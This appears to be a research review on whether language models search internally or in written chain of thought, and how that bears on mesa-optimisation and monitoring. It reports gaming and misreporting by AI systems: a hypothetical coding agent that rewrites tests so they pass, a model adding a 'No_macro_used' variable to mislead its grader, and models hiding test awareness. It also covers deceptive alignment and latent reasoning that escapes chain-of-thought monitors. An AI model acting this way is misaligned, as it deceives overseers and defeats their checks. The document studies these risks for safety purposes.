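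This looks like displacement, because the network has room for the computation but training with written steps did not produce it. Reinforcement learning did not produce it either. He and colleagues took networks that had partly learned to write out 32 rotations and rewarded them only for correct final answers. The networks ended at 71–80% accuracy with their text and below 2% without it. In an earlier attempt, the researchers had started with networks that already got everything right. Every output then earned the same reward, so reinforcement learning left the networks unchanged. The substitution view relies on this loss of training signal.

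An important weakness of the experiment is that the writing networks had never seen filler in place of their running results. He and colleagues attribute the drop on parity to the way these networks read an altered chain, since the task doesn't require a chain. With some practice at answering immediately, the networks might have shown an ability that the test missed. Parity and rotations also follow a fixed procedure, so neither involves search.

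The silent networks also had a lot of help, because their training supplied the correct running result at every position. When He and colleagues trained them on only the final answer, the networks reached 66% on parity with eight inputs and stayed at chance on anything longer. A reward for final answers gives no more guidance than this. A small network trained from scratch with such a reward would therefore have had almost no ability to reason silently, so writing would have had little to displace. A pretrained model, however, starts with some of that ability.

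## What happens when the architecture allows long hidden reasoning?

If models search in written text because a forward pass has limited depth, a network that can compute for longer before it writes should do more of its search internally. Researchers have built such networks in two main ways, both of which increase opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent computation between two readable points. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether training leads these networks to use the added depth for search.

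### Two ways to add hidden steps

An ordinary language model ends each forward pass with a vector called the last hidden state, which it converts into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, and the next pass begins with that token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the first layer. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the conversion and feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input, in place of a token's embedding (Kshirsagar, 2026, *The Weight of Silence*). Each vector fed back this way is called a latent thought. After a set number of latent thoughts, the model goes back to writing tokens.

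A latent thought can hold far more information than a single token, and the model doesn't have to commit to one option. In the six-node graph, a model that writes out its search from A has to write either B or C next. A latent thought could in principle represent B and C together, the second could represent D and E, and the third F. That would be a breadth-first search, which follows all branches together, one step at a time.

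A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) study Huginn, an open looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn's first two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly on its own output, and two final layers turn the result into token probabilities. The number of loops varied at random during training, so the final layers learned to decode the output of any loop.

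For each token, attention layers also store vectors that later tokens can read. Normally, the third loop for one token reads what the third loop stored for earlier tokens, so the number of loops limits the depth of computation however long the text gets. But storing separate vectors for every loop takes a lot of memory, so Huginn can reuse storage slots across loops. With ten loops and five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first stored, the seventh overwrites the second, and so on. The next token's first loop then reads what the previous token's sixth loop stored.

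A late result has now reached the start of a new computation without passing through the text. The working-memory argument assumed that only a written token could carry results from the top layers back to the bottom ones, which is false here. Each token can add about five loops to the chain, so depth grows with the length of the text, even if every token is filler.

The table applies these designs to a network with eight layers, arranged as in Huginn for the looped versions:

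| Design | Longest chain of layers that bypasses the text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 8 |
| Six latent thoughts before the answer | 56 |
| Middle four layers looped 30 times | 124 |
| Middle four layers looped 10 times with five shared slots, after 1,000 tokens | About 20,000 |

These are limits on what the network could do. The results from star graphs showed how much available depth ordinary training can leave unused.

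### Which problems suit which kind of reasoning

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat a problem as a graph of small operations, each of which needs the results of earlier ones. They prove that written reasoning can solve such a problem in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size, the total number of operations. Latent reasoning needs a number of steps proportional only to the graph's depth, the length of its longest chain of dependent operations.

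Suppose a model has to find the best of 1,024 candidates by comparing them in pairs. A knockout tournament takes 1,023 comparisons but only ten rounds. A model that writes one result at a time needs about 1,023 steps, while one that computes a whole round in its activations needs about ten. If the problem is instead 1,000 operations that each depend on the previous result, both models need about 1,000 steps, so latent reasoning saves no steps.

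The saving also requires a bigger network. In Xu and Sato's construction, the number of parameters grows with the size of the graph, because the network has to carry out every operation in a round at once. The eight-step problem with three options at each step has 6,561 possible sequences. Eight latent steps would be enough to explore them all if the network had room for thousands of candidates.

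Could a cleverer written method close the gap? Xu and Sato prove that in general it could not. For an input of length *n*, they compare the two kinds of reasoning when each gets a number of steps proportional to a power of log *n*:

$$\text{Latent}[\log^k n] = \mathsf{TC}^k, \qquad \text{Written}[\log^k n] \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$$

TC<sup>*k*</sup> is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve with depth proportional to log<sup>*k*</sup> *n*. The proof divides the written steps into blocks of log *n* steps and shows that a circuit of constant depth can do the work of each block. With *n* = 1,024 and *k* = 2, ignoring constants, a circuit of depth 10 can do the work of 100 written steps, whereas 100 latent steps can do the work of a circuit of depth 100. Latent steps can therefore solve problems that the same number of written steps cannot, provided that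 TC<sup>*k*</sup> contains problems that TC<sup>*k*−1</sup> does not, which most complexity theorists believe.

Written reasoning has an advantage of its own because the model samples each token at random, whereas the latent reasoning in this comparison is deterministic. Sampling lets a model estimate quantities that are too hard to compute exactly, such as the number of ways to colour a graph so that no two neighbours match. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can reliably estimate some counts that deterministic latent reasoning cannot compute exactly. Written reasoning can also sample from some distributions that latent reasoning cannot reproduce.

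Extra hidden depth therefore helps search most when a model must compare many candidates and each takes only a few steps to check. A model could already make such comparisons within a forward pass to guide a written search. A search with few candidates that each take many steps to check gains little speed from being hidden instead of written out.

### Changes of mind in a looped model

Huginn's final layers can turn the output of any loop into an answer, so Cui and Ye could see which answer the model would give if it stopped after each loop. They wrote 260 questions with four options, ran the model for 30 loops on each, and repeated this with the options in 25 different orders. One question says that starfish are not fish despite the name, and asks what they are. Huginn first spread its probability over all four options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm".

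Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking if one option led for at least three loops in a row, and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their figures for the three wrong answers add up to 100%, so a fairer baseline is one in three, which 72% is still well above.

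The number of loops also depended on the question. Huginn's probabilities took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was right, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 loops.

Cui and Ye call this search, and it does resemble search, because the prompt supplies the candidates and their probabilities rise and fall until the model settles on one. But any network that chooses between four options assigns each a probability, and an ordinary transformer's best guess can also change from layer to layer as it refines its representation of the question. Cui and Ye changed the questions rather than directly editing the model's activations, so they can't tell whether a drop in one candidate's probability caused the switch to another.

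The benefit of backtracking is uncertain for a similar reason. Accuracy was 34% higher in the cases with a switch, but these may have been questions on which a tempting wrong answer was easy to abandon. Only 52% of the switches ended at the right answer.

### A search that runs through latent thoughts

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on the same problems. Each problem lists the links of a graph as statements of the form "A is B", then names a starting node and two candidates, only one of which can be reached from the start. The training problems required following three to six links, and the hardest test problems required seven to twelve.

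| Version | What it does before answering | Three to six links | Seven to twelve links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Least reliable | Well below the latent versions |
| Pause tokens | Processes six identical blank tokens | Almost as good as the latent versions | Well below the latent versions |
| Chain of thought | Writes the shortest proof | High, but lower on longer problems | Worst |
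| Full latent | Produces six latent thoughts | Nearly perfect | Second best |
| Bottleneck latent | Produces six latent thoughts, then answers from those alone | Nearly perfect | Best |

The versions without latent thoughts had learned shortcuts. The direct and pause-token versions relied heavily on how many links pointed to each candidate. The chain-of-thought version chose its first step partly by counting the links into and out of the nodes next to the start. When Cheng and Zhang altered these counts without changing the right answer, the accuracy of these versions changed considerably, while that of the latent versions changed much less.

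To find out what the latent thoughts did, the researchers made pairs of graphs that differed only in two swapped links, which changed the right answer to the other candidate. They then copied one thought from the second graph's run into the first graph's run and let the model continue. In the bottleneck version, copying early thoughts affected the answer when the swap was near the start of the route, but only later thoughts had an effect when the swap was further along, as one would expect if the model worked outwards from the starting node. For eight-link problems with a swap at the fourth link, copying the most influential thought made the model choose the other graph's answer 69.9 percentage points more often than usual.

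Eight of the network's 20 components did most of this computation. Keeping only those eight during the latent steps preserved 90.9% of the model's choices on the longer problems, compared with 55.8% for eight components picked at random. The model did about as well with five or seven thoughts as with six. It handled routes of up to twelve links with six thoughts, so each thought must cover more than one link.

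This is internal search by the standard used for the set-merging transformers, because there are two candidates, reachability is the score, and changing the intermediate results changes the choice. The result is more surprising because the latent versions learned from final answers alone, without written proofs. Ordinary transformers trained that way on star graphs stopped improving after a few steps, but here a network that could reuse its layers found a procedure that worked on problems twice as long as those in training.

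The experiment also comes close to the missing comparison between a network that can write out its reasoning and one that can't. The latent versions learned forward search and the chain-of-thought version did not. This doesn't show that written steps displaced the search, because the direct version couldn't write steps either and also did not learn it. On this task, having room for hidden steps mattered more than being unable to write.

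The chain-of-thought version saw only the shortest proofs during training, so it never learned to write out a wrong turn and come back. The comparison therefore doesn't show that latent search generalises better than written search. Mirtaheri and colleagues found much the same failure in models trained on direct paths, but not in models trained on whole searches. A fairer test would train the chain-of-thought version on complete searches.

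### When latent thoughts do less than they seem to

The pattern was also less clear in Cheng and Zhang's full latent version, which could still read the prompt while it answered. A model that can reach the answer another way doesn't have to do as much of the work in its latent thoughts. Cheng and Zhang cite two other studies from 2026 that found signs of parallel search in latent models. Those studies then found similar signs in models with no recurrence, and the signs did not always affect the answer.

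Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined a model whose training was meant to make it reason in steps. In this method, called CODI, one network learns both to write out its working and to replace that working with six latent thoughts. Training pushes its hidden state just before the silent answer to match the one before the written answer. The task was a chain of sums in which each result depends on the last:

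$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the second result is 6 × 9 + 1 − 50 = 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. On problems of this length, the researchers could read this intermediate result from all six latent thoughts. The answer depended on it, since accuracy fell to 3.8% when they blocked the answer's access to the thoughts and the markers around them. The last input took a different route, almost directly to the answer.

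But the model did not use most of the thoughts for separate steps. After changing the second input, the researchers restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them at the marker that opens the latent thoughts fully recovered the right answer. Restoring them at the first thought recovered about 80% of answers, and at the second, about 70% in the earlier layers. At later thoughts, it recovered none, even though the intermediate result was readable there too.

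The hidden calculation did not get longer as problems did. On three-step problems, both intermediate results appeared. On problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two appeared, although the model had enough hidden thoughts to give each intermediate result its own thought on problems of up to seven steps.

Liang and Pan explain this partly by how much information each step discards. If an input is 25 and only the remainder after dividing by 50 is kept, multiplying by 25 gives either 0 or 25, depending on whether the earlier result was even or odd. Nothing else about the earlier calculation matters, so the model can often start partway through and lose little accuracy. If 50 is replaced with a prime number, multiplying by any nonzero input is reversible, so every earlier input still matters. The model most needed the full calculation in this case, but its accuracy dropped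 and the intermediate results became faint or disappeared.

The task has no candidates to search through, so it can't show whether the model searches. But it shows that added depth doesn't necessarily lead to a longer serial computation, even when the model is trained with written steps as a guide.

Kshirsagar's chess experiment found even less in the latent thoughts. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to explain its moves in five written sections, then replaced those sections with latent thoughts one at a time, and finally applied reinforcement learning. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% during reinforcement learning, compared with 52% for a version that used written reasoning at that stage. The quality of the moves, measured with the strong chess engine Stockfish, did not improve.

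Kshirsagar then altered the latent thoughts, both before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing them with one fixed vector, with no information about the board position, made no measurable difference. Neither did adding random noise of matching size. Removing the thoughts entirely reduced performance slightly. Only setting them to zero caused a collapse, leaving only 1% of moves legal before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. An all-zero vector is unlike the inputs the model was trained on, so the collapse was probably due more to the unfamiliar input than to lost information.

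Kshirsagar concludes that training with latent thoughts mainly changed the model's weights, and that the model did not use the thoughts as a scratchpad. The evidence on move legality fits this conclusion well. But checking that a move is legal requires no look-ahead, and a model that makes illegal moves 39% of the time is unlikely to be searching. We can therefore infer little from this result about latent models that are good at a task where search is useful.

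### Reinforcement learning has less to work with

The dispute is about what training rewards, and reinforcement learning has so far done little for models that reason without writing out their steps. Kshirsagar cites two cases. Ouro's developers found no significant gain from rewarding their looped language model for correct answers. They thought this was because the model was already near its limit and their software could not handle a varying number of loops. A separate group applied DeepSeek's training algorithm to a Coconut-type model and also saw no improvement. The algorithm makes the intermediate tokens of successful attempts more probable, but this model produced no such tokens.

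Suppose a Coconut model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Its latent thoughts involve no sampling, so all 16 attempts go through the same hidden steps and differ only once the model starts writing. Comparing their rewards therefore can't show whether different hidden steps would have worked better, although the training signal from the answer can still flow back and adjust the thoughts.

This weakens the prediction that lifting the depth limit would make models search internally again. The latent search that Cheng and Zhang found came from ordinary supervised training, which corrected the answer directly on every example. Looped transformers are better suited to reinforcement learning than Coconut models, because they still write tokens that it can compare. The loops add computation before each token is chosen, and training could reward models for using that computation to choose better.

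### What OpenAI has confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

The question became practical on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who said OpenAI was using recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. "Neuralese" is an informal term for reasoning a model does in vectors that people can't read.

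OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied, as mentioned earlier, that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to the same statement. Fortune (2026) reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. It describes recurrent depth as something OpenAI has begun to implement, but its quotes from Pachocki mention only "architecture changes". A week after the first report, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still called the architecture a matter of rumour.

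OpenAI has confirmed a limit on depth, but the evidence for the looped design comes mainly from one unnamed source. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests three or four loops, but this is a guess that assumes a looped model would have somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4. Two loops through 32 layers give the same depth as one pass through 64, so a small number of loops would not by itself let Astra reason for longer than an ordinary deep model.

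The main worry in the post is that loops are easy to add. Making an ordinary transformer deeper means training a larger and slower network, whereas a developer might train a looped transformer with few loops and raise the number afterwards. Huginn was trained with about 32 loops on average and could use 64. But the largest looped model in the post, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses only two loops, so using many loops may not justify the extra computation in large models.

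Even doubling a model's depth could matter. The post cites experiments on open models in which having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the time horizon without chain of thought. If that held generally, twice the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. But the experiments had several confounders, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones.

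OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the no-CoT time horizon may have grown about tenfold. Extra loops or a better base model could explain this, since OpenAI later found that both architecture and perplexity affect silent reasoning. The company also says Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain one related change, Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Raschka's explanation for Astra's shorter reasoning also involves no change of architecture. As the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 summarises it in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs to write less. This is plausible, but the model could be avoiding mistakes through either heuristics or internal look-ahead.

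### Paying a network to stop early

If extra depth could lead a model to reason internally, less depth might lead it to reason in written steps. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* tests a way to reduce depth by adding a small exit unit to a transformer after every fifth layer. For each token, the unit gives a probability of stopping there. If the network stops, its current activations go straight to the output, and the remaining layers add nothing that later tokens could use.

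Training had two stages. In the first, the network learned to stop where its prediction was already close to the one it would have made after all its layers. In the second, reinforcement learning gave it a reason to stop even earlier:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \times (\text{average exit layer}) - \beta \times D_{\text{KL}}$$

The last term penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The middle term penalises it for using layers but not for using tokens, which is the reverse of a length penalty.

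A related post, *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, gives results from the first stage on a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers tried five settings, from cautious to aggressive, and had GPT-5 rate the coherence of the output on 50 school-level mathematics problems:

| Share of tokens that stopped early | Average layers saved per token | Coherence out of 10 |
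|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 0 | 8.9 |
| 37% | 1.3 | 8.5 |
| 43% | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| 47% | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| 49% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 59% | 6.3 | 1.1 |

Using one fewer layer per token did almost no harm, but using six fewer ruined the text. In the second stage, on a model with 4 billion parameters, the cut was also small. Average use fell from 98% of the layers to about 95%, mostly because the model learned to skip the last layer. Accuracy on questions about what characters in a story believe rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%. Reinforcement learning on those questions could have raised accuracy without any penalty for depth, so the gain does not show that written reasoning replaced the skipped layers.

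As with length penalties, a model can earn this reward in an easier way than by moving its reasoning into the text. Because the penalty uses the average exit layer, a model that writes 100 tokens at layer 30 can lower its average to 25 by adding 100 filler tokens that exit at layer 20, while its useful reasoning stays as deep as before. The researchers recognise that models might produce filler that only looks like reasoning, and they left tests of whether more of the actual reasoning happens in the text for future work.

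Their argument against using small models with long chains of thought instead is relevant to the token-cost view. They argue that some operations, such as recalling a fact, take much less computation inside a forward pass than in text. Writing out the reasoning for recall adds many tokens and improves accuracy only a little, and a model that had to write down everything would use most of its tokens on steps like these. Their design therefore lets the network keep its full depth for tokens that are hard to predict. In a written search, those would probably include the tokens that choose which branch to try next. A brief internal comparison of options would be most useful there, and the penalty leaves nearly all the layers available for it.

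## If the search is written down, is there still a learned optimiser with its own objective?

If written search completely replaced internal search, a model would compare plans only by writing them out, and people could read them. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce a search nobody intended, and that the search might pursue the wrong objective. Writing the search down makes an unintended search easier to notice, but it helps much less with a wrong objective, because the network still decides which written plan is best.

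### What stays inside the network

A written search has four parts, and only the record is outside the network:

| Part | Where it happens | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing candidates | In the network | The candidates the model writes, but none that it never thinks of |
| Recording them | In the text | The whole record |
| Scoring them | In the network | Reasons, if the model gives any |
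| Deciding when to stop | In the network | Where the model stopped, but not always why |

A written judgment such as "the second plan is safer" is also part of the written record. The network produced it, and a later forward pass determines how much it affects the output.

Suppose two coding agents, X and Y, each have to deal with a program that fails its tests. Both write down the same three plans and make the same predictions about them. They score each plan with the same formula,

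$$\text{score} = w \times P(\text{program works}) + (1 - w) \times P(\text{tests pass}),$$

but *w* is 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y.

| Plan | Program works | Tests pass | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Go back to an earlier version | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rewrite the tests | 10% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.91 |

X and Y list identical plans, but X fixes the bug and Y rewrites the tests. If the developers had locked the test files during training, both models would have fixed the bug every time and earned the same reward, so training would have put no pressure on Y's *w* to change. This is the same problem as in the red doors example, except that here the search is visible.

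Hard-coded search, which Hubinger and colleagues suggested, has a similar weakness. Training a model only to predict the objective gives designers more control over what the search aims at, but the training data still don't determine what the learned objective will be in unfamiliar situations. The same would be true even if written reasoning completely replaced internal search.

Keeping the scoring inside the network might also make the objective worse. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a penalty on running time, which makes learned search less likely, also favours proxies for the real objective that are quick to compute if a search does emerge. A model that writes its search can list many candidates, but it has only one forward pass for each judgement it doesn't write out. Predicting whether tests will pass is usually easier than predicting whether a program works, so Y's criterion would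 fit into one forward pass more easily than X's. The model could write out its scoring too, but training would have to reward it for doing so.

The plans a model proposes can matter as much as how it scores them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that a model with 10¹⁵ operations available can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, so most of the work is in generating good ones. If X never proposed fixing the bug, it would go back to an earlier version, and a reader would see a reasonable choice from a poor list of options.

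### Does a model together with its text count as a mesa-optimiser?

There is a good case that a model that writes down its search is still a learned optimiser with its own objective. The definition of a mesa-optimiser requires the system to contain a search and a represented objective, but the search doesn't have to fit into one forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for a network that implements an optimisation process, not for a separate agent inside the network, and its objective is whatever criterion it uses to select its outputs. A reasoning model learns in training to propose, score and backtrack, and it uses text as its memory. On this reading, Y is a mesa-optimiser whose objective is mostly to pass tests.

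Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explicitly allows for this case. It distinguishes mesa-optimisers that form within a single forward pass from those that form across several, with tokens carrying information between passes. Millidge thought that the fixed length of a forward pass made it hard to build powerful mesa-optimisers within one, though one commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture such optimisers need.

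The post's main distinction is between direct and amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation works out the best response to a situation when it arises, as a tree search does. Amortised optimisation learns from solved problems and then maps each new situation straight to a response, which spreads the computation needed to find solutions over all their later uses. In a commenter's example, a developer can optimise directly by sampling many answers and keeping the one that a reward model rates highest, or amortise by training the language model on those ratings until its first answer is good.

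Millidge says that prompting a model to write a chain of thought elicits a very basic kind of direct optimisation. The forward passes that produce the text are mostly amortised, so a written search is a direct optimiser made from amortised parts. AlphaGo, like Leela, also combines direct and amortised optimisation.

This matters for safety because the two kinds of optimiser fail differently. Millidge expects an amortised system to stay fairly close to the behaviour in its training data, whereas a direct optimiser with enough computation can move arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. A written search could therefore reach plans that no single forward pass would produce, even if each pass did nothing unusual.

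Suppose each plan Y writes has a 1% chance of being one that rewrites the tests. If Y writes ten plans, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them will. If it writes 300, the chance is about 95%. Hubinger and colleagues describe optimisers that behave well only because they haven't yet found the strategy that best serves their objective. A model could be like this if developers test it with a short reasoning budget and deploy it with a long one.

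The case against calling the model a mesa-optimiser is about its objective. In a discussion with johnswentworth, Shah contrasted a system that *is* a search with one that *calls* a search. The first has one fixed objective, finds the plan that scores best on it and takes the first step of that plan. The second works out a useful subgoal, passes a description of the problem to a subroutine and carries out the result. Shah had not been counting the second kind as mesa-optimisers, because it was unclear what their objective would be.

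A reasoning model looks much more like the system that calls a search. It compares prices when a user asks for a cheap flight and checks logical steps when a user asks for a proof. The prompt supplies most of the objective, which changes with the task.

johnswentworth thought people work this way too. One person's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting a website's moderation policies and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The same ability to search served all of these targets, and what matters for alignment is the outermost target, because the subgoals only serve it. Shah replied that some part of the system must be choosing that target.

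That seems the right place to look in a reasoning model too. If the prompt sets the target and the model scores plans by it faithfully, the objective is the user's. Y adds a criterion that its user didn't ask for. If it does so across many different prompts, it has its own objective in the sense that matters, even if the rest of its objective varies from task to task.

However, there might be no single objective to find. In the comments on the original paper, one reader expected to see capable systems that don't divide neatly into an objective and the abilities that serve it. People don't seem to divide that way either. Someone might want a family, for example, and later decide to devote their life to public service. The reader thought this undercut the standard account of mesa-optimisation, but that such systems could be more or less dangerous than that account implies. Hubinger and colleagues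 had assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, though they added in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

People use the term even more loosely when they apply it to prediction. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, the speaker proposes that next-token prediction is a gradient-based mesa-optimiser. On this hypothesis, the transformer sorts its prompt into inputs and targets, like a small training set, and then fits them. In a forum exchange on the same question, one writer said that pretraining already finds a mesa-optimiser that learns from context. The other preferred the term "mesa-induction", because a system can predict well, and even plan ahead in its text, without pursuing anything. The first writer accepted this term and said they had not meant to imply agency.

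"Mesa-induction" is a more useful term for a network fitting examples in its prompt, because the network has an objective only in the sense that it reduces its prediction error. If that were enough, almost every language model would count as a learned optimiser with its own objective, and the label would not help us tell whether a model aims to pass tests rather than write working programs.

### Translating activations into words

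The text may leave out a criterion like Y's, so finding it requires evidence from inside the network. In the medical cases described earlier, the patient's sex influenced many diagnoses but almost never appeared among the stated reasons. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a way to look for such omissions by turning activations into readable text.

The method uses two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

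$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. A description can score well without making sense to a person, so the researchers first trained both copies on short texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. This gave scores of 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the copies were probably not using a hidden code.

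One experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 closely resembles the example of X and Y. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, Opus always gave an odd number. With it, Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations referred to the reward and to both odd and even answers as open possibilities.

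The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the activations at one token of the prompt. Opus gave odd numbers more often than after a random change, so its internal representation of the reward had influenced the choice. A model that represents two candidates and a score that affects its choice would nearly meet this report's definition of internal search, but a simple rule to follow the reward would produce the same result.

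The result is fragile, because the share of even answers depended heavily on the size of the reward and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. It also doesn't show that Opus has a lasting objective of its own, since the criterion came from the prompt.

A more troubling case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". In the descriptions of its activations, the variable was a way to mislead the grader. None of that reasoning appeared in the model's output.

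Anthropic also looked for signs that models recognise tests. In a test of whether Opus would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions indicated 16% of the time that Opus thought it was being tested, though Opus never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

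These percentages are useful mainly for comparison. The researchers counted a response as aware if any of 50 sampled tokens produced a description that mentioned a test, so sampling more tokens would raise the figure. On a blackmail scenario, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. But the measurements fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when they altered the model's internal representation of being tested. This is fairly good evidence that the measurements track something real, but not that the awareness changed what the model did.

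The descriptions also contain many errors. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they are right about general topics around 64% of the time but about specific details, such as quotations or numbers, only 24% of the time. Researchers can check claims about the prompt against the prompt, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is a language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It also describes one point in the computation and can't reveal which algorithm the network is running, so a description that mentions two options doesn't establish that the network searched.

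### When the model makes its choice

The written reasoning is more informative if the model hasn't chosen an answer before writing it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studies models that defend a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and suggests they may commit to the answer early and then write a justification for it. Esakkiraja and colleagues could sometimes predict a model's tool use before it wrote anything. When they pushed the model's activations against the decision, it deliberated for longer.

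*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that can abstain from acting. A quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe on the activations predicted the decision no better than the text alone did. It scored 0.64–0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the end of the reasoning, its score jumped to 0.976. *Why2Speak* warns that a probe at that point may be picking up a decision the model has just written down, which could explain some of the jump. Still, the low earlier scores suggest that the reasoning wasn't a justification for a choice already made. But even if the model chooses late, the text may not show its criterion, because the model can use the last few forward passes to weigh everything it has written.

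### What people could see that they can't see now

Displacing search into written steps would still make long plans much easier to notice. If models can look only a few steps ahead internally, a plan with 1,000 dependent steps has to leave a written trace, which at 20 tokens per step would be 20,000 tokens long. Length would then be a sign of effort. Someone who asked a model to rename a file and saw 20,000 tokens of reasoning would have good reason to read them. The sign is rough, because some written steps don't contribute to the answer and a model can learn to write more densely.

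A written record also lets others score the plans. A second model with X's criterion could read Y's list, score the chosen plan at 0.19 and raise an alarm, without access to Y's activations. This works only if Y writes its plans down and the second model doesn't share Y's preference.

The record must also stay readable. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak names four threats to this: reasoning that drifts away from ordinary English, direct training pressure on the text, indirect effects of other training, and a shift to latent reasoning. OpenAI has already applied direct pressure by accident, when it graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer guessed there was about a 3% chance that this had taught the models not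 to mention power-seeking goals or other worrying things.

### Preferences that need no search

Hubinger and colleagues considered deceptive alignment especially dangerous. In this case, a misaligned optimiser understands what training rewards and complies only as a means to its own ends, until it no longer has to. A model that had to work this out in writing would reveal its plan, at least the first time. But the argument for complying is only a few steps long, which may be short enough for a forward pass, and a model could also have read it during pretraining. Once the model has reached the conclusion, training can reinforce acting on it directly. This would be a form of amortised optimisation, and later chains of thought might contain no trace of the plan.

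A model can act on simpler preferences without a plan. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 things that reward models supposedly favour, then taught it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The model put chocolate in every recipe and asked for tips. It could do either from habit, without comparing alternatives, even though one motivation connected all of these behaviours.

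An AI auditor without access to the training data then tried to discover the motivation that researchers had planted. Even when it could read descriptions of the model's activations, it succeeded in only 12–15% of attempts, compared with fewer than 3% with other tools. A complete record of the model's written searches might not have helped much more, since the model can add chocolate to a recipe without searching.
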